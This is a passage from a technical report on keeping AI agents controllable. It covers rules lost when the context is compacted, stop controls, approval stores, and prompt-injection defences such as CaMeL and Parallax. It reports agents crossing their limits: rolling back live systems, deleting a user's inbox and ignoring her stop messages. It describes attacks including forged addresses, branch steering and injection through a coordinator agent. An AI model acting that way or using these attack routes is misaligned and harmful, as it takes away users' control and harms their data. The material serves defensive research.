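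Chen then used another model to judge whether the rule was still in the summary. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where it was judged to have survived, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was judged missing. These counts cover five of the models and include some histories with hostile text. When three judges rescored 81 episodes by majority vote, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

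Whether an agent still follows a rule after compaction also depends on how the rule entered the context. In tests with three models and the five company-specific tasks, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was an instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry from memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. Compaction made no difference when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every call. This result follows almost directly from the design, since the harness does not summarise the system message. But a person who types a rule into a chat window, as Yue did, puts it in the part that the harness compacts.

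In another test, one model wrote the summary and a different one continued the work. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 episodes in each cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. The choice of agent also mattered. With the same DeepSeek summariser, the DeepSeek agent broke the rule almost three times as often as the Claude agent, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent. Still, the summariser was the larger source of variation, and a team that tests only the agent would miss it.

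As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, and the rate was 78% after four rounds.

Chen's remedy is to pin the rule. The harness copies it into a separate buffer that is not summarised, reinserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. Pinning did not make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with the rule pinned, against 90% with the rule in an ordinary, uncompacted history.

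The harness first has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues tested a small model that reads only the user's messages and keeps a list of lasting instructions, which the harness adds after each summary. The model caught more than 90% of these instructions overall, but only 88% of those about what the agent may do, such as Yue's. About one such rule in eight would still be lost. A user can avoid that risk by marking the rule explicitly, if the harness has a place for it.

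### A lost rule and an available action

Losing a rule does no harm if the agent cannot do what the rule forbids. Researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab built an experiment around this point. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied three factors independently:

- Pressure on the task, such as a deadline or a shortage of storage.
- Whether a progress summary replaced the history and left out the limits on the agent's authority.
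- Whether the simulated environment offered a forbidden action that would work.

The agent always had a permitted way to finish. The main study tested six kinds of work with five models under all eight combinations of the factors, running each setup five times for a total of 1,200 runs. A run counted as a loss of control only if a forbidden action took effect, so attempts that the system blocked did not count. The results below combine both levels of pressure, with 300 runs in each cell.

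| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the context | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing from the summary | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the definition, since an agent cannot carry out an action that the environment does not offer. This is why the two conditions must coincide, and why a narrow credential, such as one that lets an agent read mail but not delete it, works as a second barrier. The 9% is more informative about models, because it means that agents sometimes crossed the limits when they could, even though the limits were visible to them.

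Pressure had a much smaller effect. In runs where the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49% to 61%, though the rate fell slightly for one of the five models.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether loss of control came from compaction itself or only from omitting the limits. They compared three versions of the context in four kinds of work, with 100 runs of each version. Agents never lost control when they had the full history or a summary that kept the limits. When the summary left the limits out, they lost control at a rate of 87%.

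In one task, the operator told the agent to prepare a rollback of a failed software release but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a test failed. When a test failed, the agent asked the release owner what to do if its summary included these limits, but the same model rolled back the live system if the summary omitted them.

The 87% measures what agents do once the limits are gone, and it is not a forecast for ordinary use. The researchers deliberately left the limits out of the summaries, chose four kinds of work in which agents had already failed often, and ran all of them under pressure. The summary in the rollback task even mentioned that a direct rollback was available.

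### Real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They took 44 real coding sessions in which the harness had compacted the history, and used a model to extract 269 instructions that users had given before the compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

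The researchers then checked whether the agents followed the instructions that became relevant again. Agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.28), and its rough 95% interval runs from 9 percentage points fewer violations among dropped instructions to 29 points more. The data are consistent with no effect or a fairly large one, but not with a jump like the one from 0% to 87%.

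The gap between the experiments and the real sessions has several likely causes. The experiments always steered the agent towards the forbidden action, whereas half of the dropped instructions in the real sessions never mattered again. Real users can also repeat an instruction when they see something going wrong. And the agent can recover many instructions about a program by rereading its files, but not an order to wait for approval. Agents broke 4 of 7 dropped instructions about how to work, compared with 3 of 19 kept ones. The effect may therefore be stronger for rules like Yue's, but seven cases are too few to rely on.

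In the program-building tests, the agents broke dropped rules about twice as often as kept ones, though they broke both in well under 1% of cases. This difference could also be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, in ten of them before the first compaction.

In the real sessions, 26 of the 33 violations concerned instructions that were still in the summary. Even if the other seven all happened because compaction dropped the instruction, perfect compaction would have prevented only about a fifth of the total. A rule that protects something valuable is well worth pinning, because pinning takes so little effort, but preventing most of the violations in these sessions would have required some other control.

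### Which memory settings matter

In the terms of the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, the experiments point to four sensitivity points for controllability.

| Setting | Evidence | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harness keeps the rule | Compaction adds 50 points to violations for a user's instruction and none for a system message or a pinned rule | Someone must identify the rule |
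| Which model writes the summary | 7% to 13% violations with GLM's summaries, 33% to 93% with DeepSeek's | A better summariser may charge more |
| Length of the summary | 7% violations at 300 words, 28% at 15 | The harness resends a longer summary with every call |
| When the harness compacts | More rules survive when the history is short | Compacting early means compacting more often |

The best value for the last setting is unclear. Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of rules could survive when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but far fewer did at 100,000. However, Salle and colleagues found that losses build up with repeated compaction, from about one of three rules after the first to nearly two by the tenth. GPT-5.4 compacted its history 15 times per run when the limit was 160,000 tokens and twice when it was 380,000. Neither study followed the same rule through whole sessions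 at different limits, so we don't know which effect is larger.

The length of the summary is a tradeoff point because a longer summary improves control but raises cost. An English word takes about 1.3 tokens, so a 300-word summary is roughly 400 tokens and a 15-word summary is about 20. If the agent makes 200 more calls, the longer summary adds about 76,000 input tokens. VelvetShark puts the discount for repeated text at about 90%, which reduces the added cost to that of about 7,600 new tokens. The longer summary also fills the context window a little sooner.

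But a very short summary saves few tokens compared with the rest that the agent uses. The 20,000 tokens of recent messages that OpenClaw keeps would add up to 4 million over the same 200 calls, even if nothing new arrived. A summary can also be too short to save anything. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) points out that coding agents then have to rediscover what they had just learned, which takes extra tokens and time.

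Pinning the most important rules exempts them from this tradeoff. A pinned rule of 47 tokens adds 9,400 tokens over 200 calls, about an eighth of what the longer summary adds, and it stays in the context however short the summary is. Anything that nobody thought to pin is still subject to the tradeoff.

### Memory that lasts between sessions

After the deletion, Yue's agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. OpenClaw keeps such rules in a file called MEMORY.md. Because the harness reads the file from disk, the rule survives compaction and applies in later sessions. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* lists the file as one of the safeguards she could have used.

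A difference in the harness explains why this seems to conflict with Chen's finding that rules from memory are nearly as vulnerable as rules from chat. Chen's test kept the memory entry in the history and summarised it with everything else, while OpenClaw reloads the file. A product that advertises memory may do either, so its users need to know which method it uses.

Even when the file is reloaded, the rule may not reach the model. By default, OpenClaw truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters, which can remove a rule near the end. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the second agent receives only two of the standing files, which don't include MEMORY.md.

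*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of rule files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. As in Dhuri's experiments with rules files, the text may influence the agent, but it cannot block a request.

Harnesses also merge old entries in an agent's lasting memory, which can remove limits on what the agent may do. Shah and Kathrotia report that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged entry kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. If Yue had once approved the deletion of ten newsletters, for example, a merged note that she approves of deleting newsletters would turn one decision into a standing permission. In the tests, storing each memory with a label that recorded its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed. Anything the agent reads can also end up in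 its memory. In another experiment, a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later followed them on other websites.

For these reasons, Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep active approvals in a separate store that the agent cannot change. Each approval has its own identifier, and the harness records how many times the agent has used it. For an inbox, this could work as follows:

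1. The agent submits a list of messages that it suggests deleting.
2. The user removes some of them and approves the rest.
3. The harness stores the identifiers of the approved messages.
4. The delete tool accepts only those identifiers, and each of them only once.

Neither compaction nor saving the run and resuming it later can affect this arrangement. Even if the agent loses all its instructions, the tool still won't delete anything that hasn't been approved. The store also records who approved each deletion and when, which makes the deletions easier to audit. The user has to read the list while the agent waits, but Yue had already accepted both when she told the agent to suggest deletions and wait.

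### A stop control outside the conversation

OpenClaw had a way to stop an agent without involving the model, but Yue's messages didn't trigger it. According to the documentation text in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the harness at the time of the incident aborted a run if the user sent `/stop` or one of six words alone: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". None of these was on the list, so the harness treated them as ordinary conversation.

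Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added all three of her phrases, along with others in several languages, and began to ignore punctuation at the end. It still requires the phrase to be the whole message. A looser rule could stop the agent when a user writes "stop suggesting receipts" and wants it to carry on. Adding phrases reduces the number of real stop requests the strict rule misses, but it will still miss some because people in a panic may use words that aren't on the list.

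With a stop button, the user doesn't have to know which words will stop the agent. OpenClaw's web control panel already had one, but Yue was using a messaging app on her phone. A stop control therefore has to be available wherever the user supervises the agent, and it has to reach the harness directly. The harness should then refuse further tool calls and end any command still running. Blocking the model's next call would not end a loop that an earlier command had already started, and one of the commands on Yue's screen included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

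An agent's controllability depends on how quickly it can be stopped. An agent that deletes 100 messages a minute will delete about eight more if the stop takes five seconds, and 400 more if it takes four minutes. Users can easily test this by starting a long, harmless job, sending a stop from their phone and counting the actions the agent takes afterwards.

A newer version of OpenClaw, 2026.9.2, also lets users on some connections correct ongoing work before the model finishes its response, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). This helps when the agent has misunderstood the job, but the correction is still text that the model may not follow, so in an emergency the user needs the harness to act without relying on the model.

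Even an immediate stop works only if someone notices the problem. Yue was looking at the chat when the commands appeared. If she had left the agent to work through her inbox overnight, the stop button would not have helped, but a delete tool that checks for approval would still have blocked the unapproved deletions.

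## CaMeL: separating planning from execution

Summer Yue's agent probably lost an instruction when its context window filled. Prompt injection instead adds an instruction that the user never gave.

Ge and colleagues contrast the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result, with a workflow whose steps are fixed in advance. The loop lets the agent adapt when a file is missing or a test fails. It also lets any text that a tool returns influence the next tool call, because the model receives all text as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish the user's words from anyone else's. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the example of an email with instructions for an assistant, Marvin, to delete all of its owner's mail.

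His remedy was to use two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can ask it to display without reading the contents. An instruction hidden in the mail can then corrupt a summary, but it cannot make the assistant call a tool.

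Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, found a flaw in this arrangement and proposed a system called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that if the quarantined model looks up an email address in a document, anyone who can edit the document can supply a false one. The agent still follows the planned steps, but it sends the message to the attacker.

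### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL has four parts:

- The privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python and never sees what the tools return.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted data. The program calls it like a function, and it returns a value of a set type, such as an email address.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags each value with its source and with who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name.
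- The policies are Python functions that the interpreter runs at each tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, describes. A policy uses the tags to decide whether the call may go ahead.

In the example that Debenedetti and colleagues use, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In simplified form, the privileged model might write this program:

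```
notes    = find_recent_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

| Line | What the interpreter records | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the notes | Source: a file that others may be able to edit | None |
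| 2. Extract the name | Comes from the notes | None |
| 3. Extract the address | Comes from the notes | None |
| 4. Fetch the document | Comes from the user's drive, under a name from the notes | None |
| 5. Send the email | Combines the address and the document | Yes, unless the user's policy already trusts the address |

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes. If he adds an order to forward the payroll folder, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model has no tools. If he replaces Bob's address with his own, the program still reaches line 5, but the address fails the policy check and the interpreter prompts the user before sending. The prompt protects the user only if she notices that the address isn't Bob's.

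The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the document's name to that of the payroll file. The recipient check would then pass, since Bob is a trusted contact. Stopping this attack takes a second policy, which checks that the recipient is on the list of people allowed to read the file. Someone has to write that policy and keep the list up to date.

An approval prompt before every tool call would interrupt the user three times here: to find the notes, to fetch the document and to send it. CaMeL prompts the user at most once, at the step where untrusted data could cause harm outside the system.

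### Results with and without the defence

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker pursues by planting text in tool outputs. They wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later researchers have measured CaMeL's effect on newer models and its drawbacks.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under one coordinating agent and ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each configuration. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

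| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, gained little because they already resisted nearly all of these attacks. But the benchmark's attacks may be weaker than attacks adapted to the target. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model they tried.

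The researchers tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because CaMeL committed to a plan too early, and the program lacked a step that a tool's result later showed was needed. The researchers also had to document the output format of every tool beforehand, because the planner writes code to handle results it will never receive.

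They ran these tests without any policies, so the figures cover only the losses from the separation itself, and the false-address attack would still have worked. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching the policies on halved its task success. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) report a similar loss for a related design. Its data-flow checks cut attack success on AgentDojo to zero, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

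The loss is large because many legitimate jobs depend on untrusted data. Paying an invoice, for example, means sending money to an account number that arrived with the invoice. A strict rule blocks the payment whether the number is genuine or forged.

### Later versions

CaMeL handles one request at a time, but assistants increasingly remember earlier work. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker forged the invoice, the false account number is saved to memory, and on Tuesday it looks like the agent's own information. SPA stores each result with its security label and shows later planners only a description of the result, for example that an invoice exists. When a program uses the stored value, it gets the label too.

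SPA also checks the whole plan before any tool runs, whereas CaMeL checks each call as the program reaches it. If CaMeL refuses the fifth call, the first four have already taken effect, and someone may have to undo them.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for, because the planner can't predict which window or pop-up will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a program that covers the possibilities in advance. At each step, a quarantined model describes the screen and judges whether a prediction such as "a cookie banner is visible" is true, and the program follows the matching branch. The average program had 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of its code never ran. Programs for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines and four branches.

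The researchers report that this design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the design solved 28% of the same 109 tasks. The single-attempt figure is the better guide for an agent working in a live account, where each failed attempt may leave changes behind. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again at every step, without showing it the tool results, used 29.6 times as many and did no better on single attempts.

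Screens also expose a weakness that policies can't easily fix. An attacker can place a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, so that the program takes its branch for closing cookie banners and clicks through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker only chooses among steps already in the plan. A policy can judge an email by its recipient, but it can't judge a click by its coordinates without knowing what is on the screen. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and consulting a second model, but attacks got past both.

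Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. In their example, an agent must not reveal a customer's balance. If a program sends an email only when the balance is high, CaMeL blocks it. But CaMeL doesn't block an indirect version, which sets a variable to true, changes it to false if the balance is low, and sends the email if the variable is still true. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the line that changes the variable, so it never tags the variable as secret and allows the email. An attacker can't insert such code directly because the trusted planner writes the program. The gap therefore matters most if the planner happens to write code like this.

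Their answer is a small programming language, with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. With its checks always on, an agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. A program can mark untrusted data as trusted only through an explicit instruction, so a reviewer knows where to look. If the result holds outside banking, it removes much of the loss in task completion caused by enforcing policies.

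### What a fixed plan does for oversight

A person can inspect the program before anything happens, provided she can read code and makes the effort. Afterward, a reviewer can find the line that made any tool call, the request that led to the program, and the source of every value in the call. By contrast, Jer Crane had to ask the PocketOS agent why it had acted.

A log of refused calls needs its own protection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis of such designs, shows that an attacker who sees refused calls with their contents can learn about the private data behind them. Showing only which tool the system refused reveals nothing about that data.

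A fixed plan might also have helped in the two incidents described earlier, although neither involved an attacker. At PocketOS, a program written from the request alone would probably have stopped with an error at the credential mismatch, because the planner would have had no reason to include a search for other tokens. Yue asked for suggestions, so a program for her request should have contained no delete command. Compaction also can't remove a limit that an interpreter enforces. The experiments tested CaMeL against attackers, though, so its effect on this kind of overreach is only inferred.

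In the terms of the tradeoff method, the results identify three parameters that matter.

| Parameter | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| More branches in the plan (11 to 40 in the computer-use tests) | Tasks solved in three attempts rise from 18% to 58% | A reviewer has 213 lines to read instead of 72, and an attacker has more branches to steer into |
| Stricter checks on data | The agent stops acting on forged values | SPA completes 29% of tasks instead of 53% |
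| Planning again at every step | No gain on single attempts (33% against 42%) | Tokens rise from 1.88 to 29.6 times the undefended amount |

Of these, the number of branches makes oversight hardest. A five-line program for emailing a document is easy to check, but a program that handles everything a website might display is longer than most users will read, and the code that makes it robust usually doesn't run.

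### Harmful requests and repeated questions

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If an employee asks the agent to send the customer list to a competitor, the planner writes a program that does so, and only a policy covering that list can stop it. The same applies when the planner misunderstands a harmless request and writes a destructive step. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt among the system's main gaps. Attackers can also exploit this trust when a user pastes a stranger's email into the request, because the privileged model then reads the email.

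Given this objection, CaMeL can't replace review of the plan or narrow credentials. The separation prevents outsiders from changing the plan, but someone still has to judge whether the plan is acceptable, and narrow credentials limit the damage if that judgment is wrong.

The policies are also difficult to manage in practice. AgentDojo's office assistant has 24 tools for email, calendar and files, and somebody must decide which data each tool may use and when the system should ask the user for approval. Debenedetti and colleagues admit that users have to write and maintain these rules, and that approval requests can tire them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can manage it, since he still struggles with Amazon's permission system.

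SPA's results give a rough idea of how many questions a strict policy would raise. With its checks on, it completed 24 fewer of every 100 tasks, mostly because it refused plans that used outside data. If it asked a person instead, it would ask about one task in four. At 20 seconds per question, answering would take only eight minutes per 100 tasks. But these tasks contained no attack, so the right answer was always yes, and a user who has approved several hundred harmless payments is poorly prepared to notice a forged one.

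Allowing actions that send data to known recipients without confirmation means fewer approval requests for the user, but it also allows the payroll attack described above. Choosing which destinations to trust therefore means balancing controllability against the user's time, much like setting the $100 limit in the expense example.

### Parallax: checking the action instead of protecting the planner

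*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) also separates reasoning from execution. Whereas CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner, Parallax lets the model read anything and assumes that an attacker may already control it. The model runs in a process that cannot access files, run commands or call tools. It can only propose actions to a second process, which checks each proposal and carries out those that pass.

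The checks run in order of increasing cost:

1. Fixed rules allow or deny an action by its type and target, such as any attempt to read a folder of keys. This takes less than a millisecond.
2. A list of 37 dangerous patterns and a trained classifier examine what the rules leave open. Either can block. The median delay is 1.9 seconds, which Fokou attributes mostly to a slow software connection.
3. A separate language model judges ambiguous actions, up to 100 times a day by default, with a median delay of 2.1 seconds.
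4. A person decides the rest. If nobody answers within five minutes, the system refuses.

Fokou tested the checks on 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones, without using a model to propose the actions. The two settings differ in whether the classifier also examines seven common types of action, including writing files and sending email.

| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
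|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 (36%) |

Catching the last three attacks brings many false alarms. In a run of 200 tool calls, two of them dangerous, a 36% false-alarm rate would mean about 71 needless refusals, and few people would leave such a setting on. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms, because Fokou had trained it to detect injected text and it misclassified ordinary file contents and emails as attacks. Training it on agents' actions might narrow the gap between the settings.

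The default result is uncertain because zero false alarms in 50 actions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, or some 12 refusals in the same run. Fokou also added rules and 17 patterns after early tests exposed gaps, so the block rates partly measure how well he fitted the system to known attacks. When he ran three current models as agents, they refused every harmful request without the system's help, so its benefit in everyday use is unclear. The human role is nearly untested. Only four of the 12 cases designed to reach a person did so, and a script gave the answers.

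The third check evaluates each action without access to the conversation, which protects it from misleading text there but also prevents it from taking into account what the user authorised. All three attacks that passed under the default setting were ambiguous actions, including deleting a temporary file. CaMeL's planner, by contrast, writes its program from the user's request and includes only the steps it selected to fulfil that request. A designer could run CaMeL's tool calls through Parallax's fixed rules, which add almost no delay and produced no false alarms in the test.

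Parallax also saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, which makes a bad action more likely to be reversible. Such a copy wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose data was stored on Railway's servers.

### One planner and several executors

Larger systems often have one agent that plans and hands parts of the job to others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared this arrangement with four alternatives in 260 configurations, using nine models and six benchmarks. Every system had the same tools and token budget. The error factor in the table estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the runs.

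| Arrangement | Error factor | Tasks completed | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | None |
| Independent agents, results joined at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |
| Coordinator plus messages between agents | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |

The difference between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests that a coordinator stops most errors from spreading, which is plausible because the coordinator checks each agent's work before using it. Independent agents left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for agents under a coordinator.

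Independent agents had an error factor of 17.2, but they failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent (63.0% versus 53.4%). Agents with a coordinator failed almost exactly as many tasks as a single agent. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems, the error factor did not significantly predict performance.

The type of task mattered far more. A coordinator raised success on financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. It halved success on a crafting game in which each step depends on the one before. A coordinator helps oversight by letting a person read all the delegated jobs in one place, though the study didn't involve human supervisors. But a coordinator takes nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, and each turn adds to the record that somebody may have to review.

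Delegating work from one agent to another can also undo CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second sent messages, and a coordinator directed both. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an attacker's instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the summary into its order to the messaging agent. That agent treats the coordinator's messages as user requests, so its planner read the attacker's instruction and added an email to its program.

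Their fix separates the instruction in each order from the data that tools return. The receiving agent's planner sees the instruction and gets the data as variables that it can use but not read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains tool output. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, and task success on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

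Kim and colleagues credit coordinators with catching errors by reading what the other agents return, but a CaMeL planner must not read those outputs. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead, and the coordinator's program continued as if the data were correct. The program can have a quarantined model check whether the data match the request and branch on the result, as the computer-use version does with screens. But that model reads the untrusted data, so an attacker who controls the data may be able to influence the result.

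## Magentic-UI and LangGraph: approving plans and pausing at steps

CaMeL's plans are programs, which many users can't read. Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, writes its plans in English so that the user can check and change them before the agent starts. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) accept some loss of flexibility in return, since these plans can't contain branches or parallel steps. Plans in English are also harder to enforce than code, because software can't easily tell whether they permit a given tool call.

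### From a request to an accepted plan

Magentic-UI has a coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, which directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It treats the user as one more member of the team and can assign steps to her. A task runs as follows:

1. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then drafts a plan in which each step has a title, some details and the name of an agent. A request for a table of recent research papers, for example, gives two steps: search for the papers, then create the file.
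2. The user edits the steps directly or describes the changes in a message. Nothing runs until she accepts the plan.
3. The Orchestrator hands out the steps one at a time and keeps checking whether the plan still works. If it decides on a new plan, the user has to approve that one too.
4. Before each action, an "action guard" considers whether the action can be undone. Developers label every type of action in advance. Scrolling never needs approval and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button might, so a language model decides whether to ask.
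5. The agent's browser appears beside the conversation. The user can take it over at any moment by clicking in it, for example to enter payment details, and then hand it back.

The researchers tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake update notices and web pages with hidden instructions, and none worked with the default settings. When they switched the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent steal private keys, and log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval button therefore protects the user only if the agent can't reach it, and on Railway's local server the agent could also reach the `confirm: true` reply.

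### What the simulated user contributed

Mozannar and colleagues measured the value of human help by replacing the person with a language model. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
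| A stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model, with notes on how to solve each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The agent with the well-informed user completed 21.6 more tasks per hundred but asked for help in only one task in ten, so the requests for help can't explain all of the gain. The simulated user also gave feedback on the plans and answered the question itself in the 18% of tasks where the agent produced no answer. The user's notes often contained the correct answer, so much of the improvement may come from the user doing the task. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of reviewing the plan.

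Magentic-UI's agent rarely asked the user for help because it was instructed to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the wording of that instruction by using the system informally, since they had no measure of the right moment to interrupt someone.

Researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each, with three tasks running at once. Participants often edited the plans, mostly to add personal preferences. Half of them thought adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval, though several wanted to approve payments. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust the result anyway.

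The researchers found a more basic problem with accepted plans. An agent often did more within a step than its description covered, and it could change its approach during a step without going back to the Orchestrator. The action guard catches some of these extra actions, but its labels show whether an action can be undone, not whether it belongs to the plan.

### Plausible but wrong plans

Approving a plan also does little good if people can't recognise a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 participants recruited online. Each participant supervised an agent through six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip. Only the plans for the first three had faults.

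The researchers divided the participants into four groups of about 60. One group watched the agent plan and act by itself. A second could edit the plan, and a third could approve or change each action, which appeared on a card with its arguments. The fourth had both kinds of control.

The faults were easy to miss. In the currency task, the agent had to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan listed both transactions under one main step. The harness turned each main step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The credit card plan left out a step to look up the full card number from its last five digits. In the repair task, an unnecessary final step led the agent to submit the same request twice.

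Between 79% and 97% of the participants who could not edit the plans trusted each faulty one. Editing did not make participants' trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality because participants spoiled good plans more often than they repaired bad ones. The table shows how often the agent produced a correct result.

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
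|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (correct plan, wrong route chosen) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages are not statistically significant, but the individual tasks show which errors each form of approval lets people correct. In the currency task, participants who approved only actions could correct the proposed purchase but couldn't add the missing sale. In the trip task, the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It made this choice after planning, so only participants who checked its actions had a chance to correct it.

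The agent still failed in about a third of the 717 cases where the final plan was of high quality. In nearly half of those failures, it chose the right action but used a wrong argument, such as an incorrect date or account.

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, so current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. The finding about people is less likely to be out of date, since a stronger model's rare errors will probably look at least as plausible. However, the participants had little at stake beyond a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and someone exchanging her own money might read more carefully. Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

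### How LangGraph pauses a run

To check arguments that don't exist yet when the agent plans, a person has to see the action just before it happens. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, lets developers build an agent as a graph of steps called nodes and pause it inside any of them:

1. The code in a node calls a function named `interrupt` and passes it whatever the approver needs to see.
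2. The function raises an exception, which stops the node.
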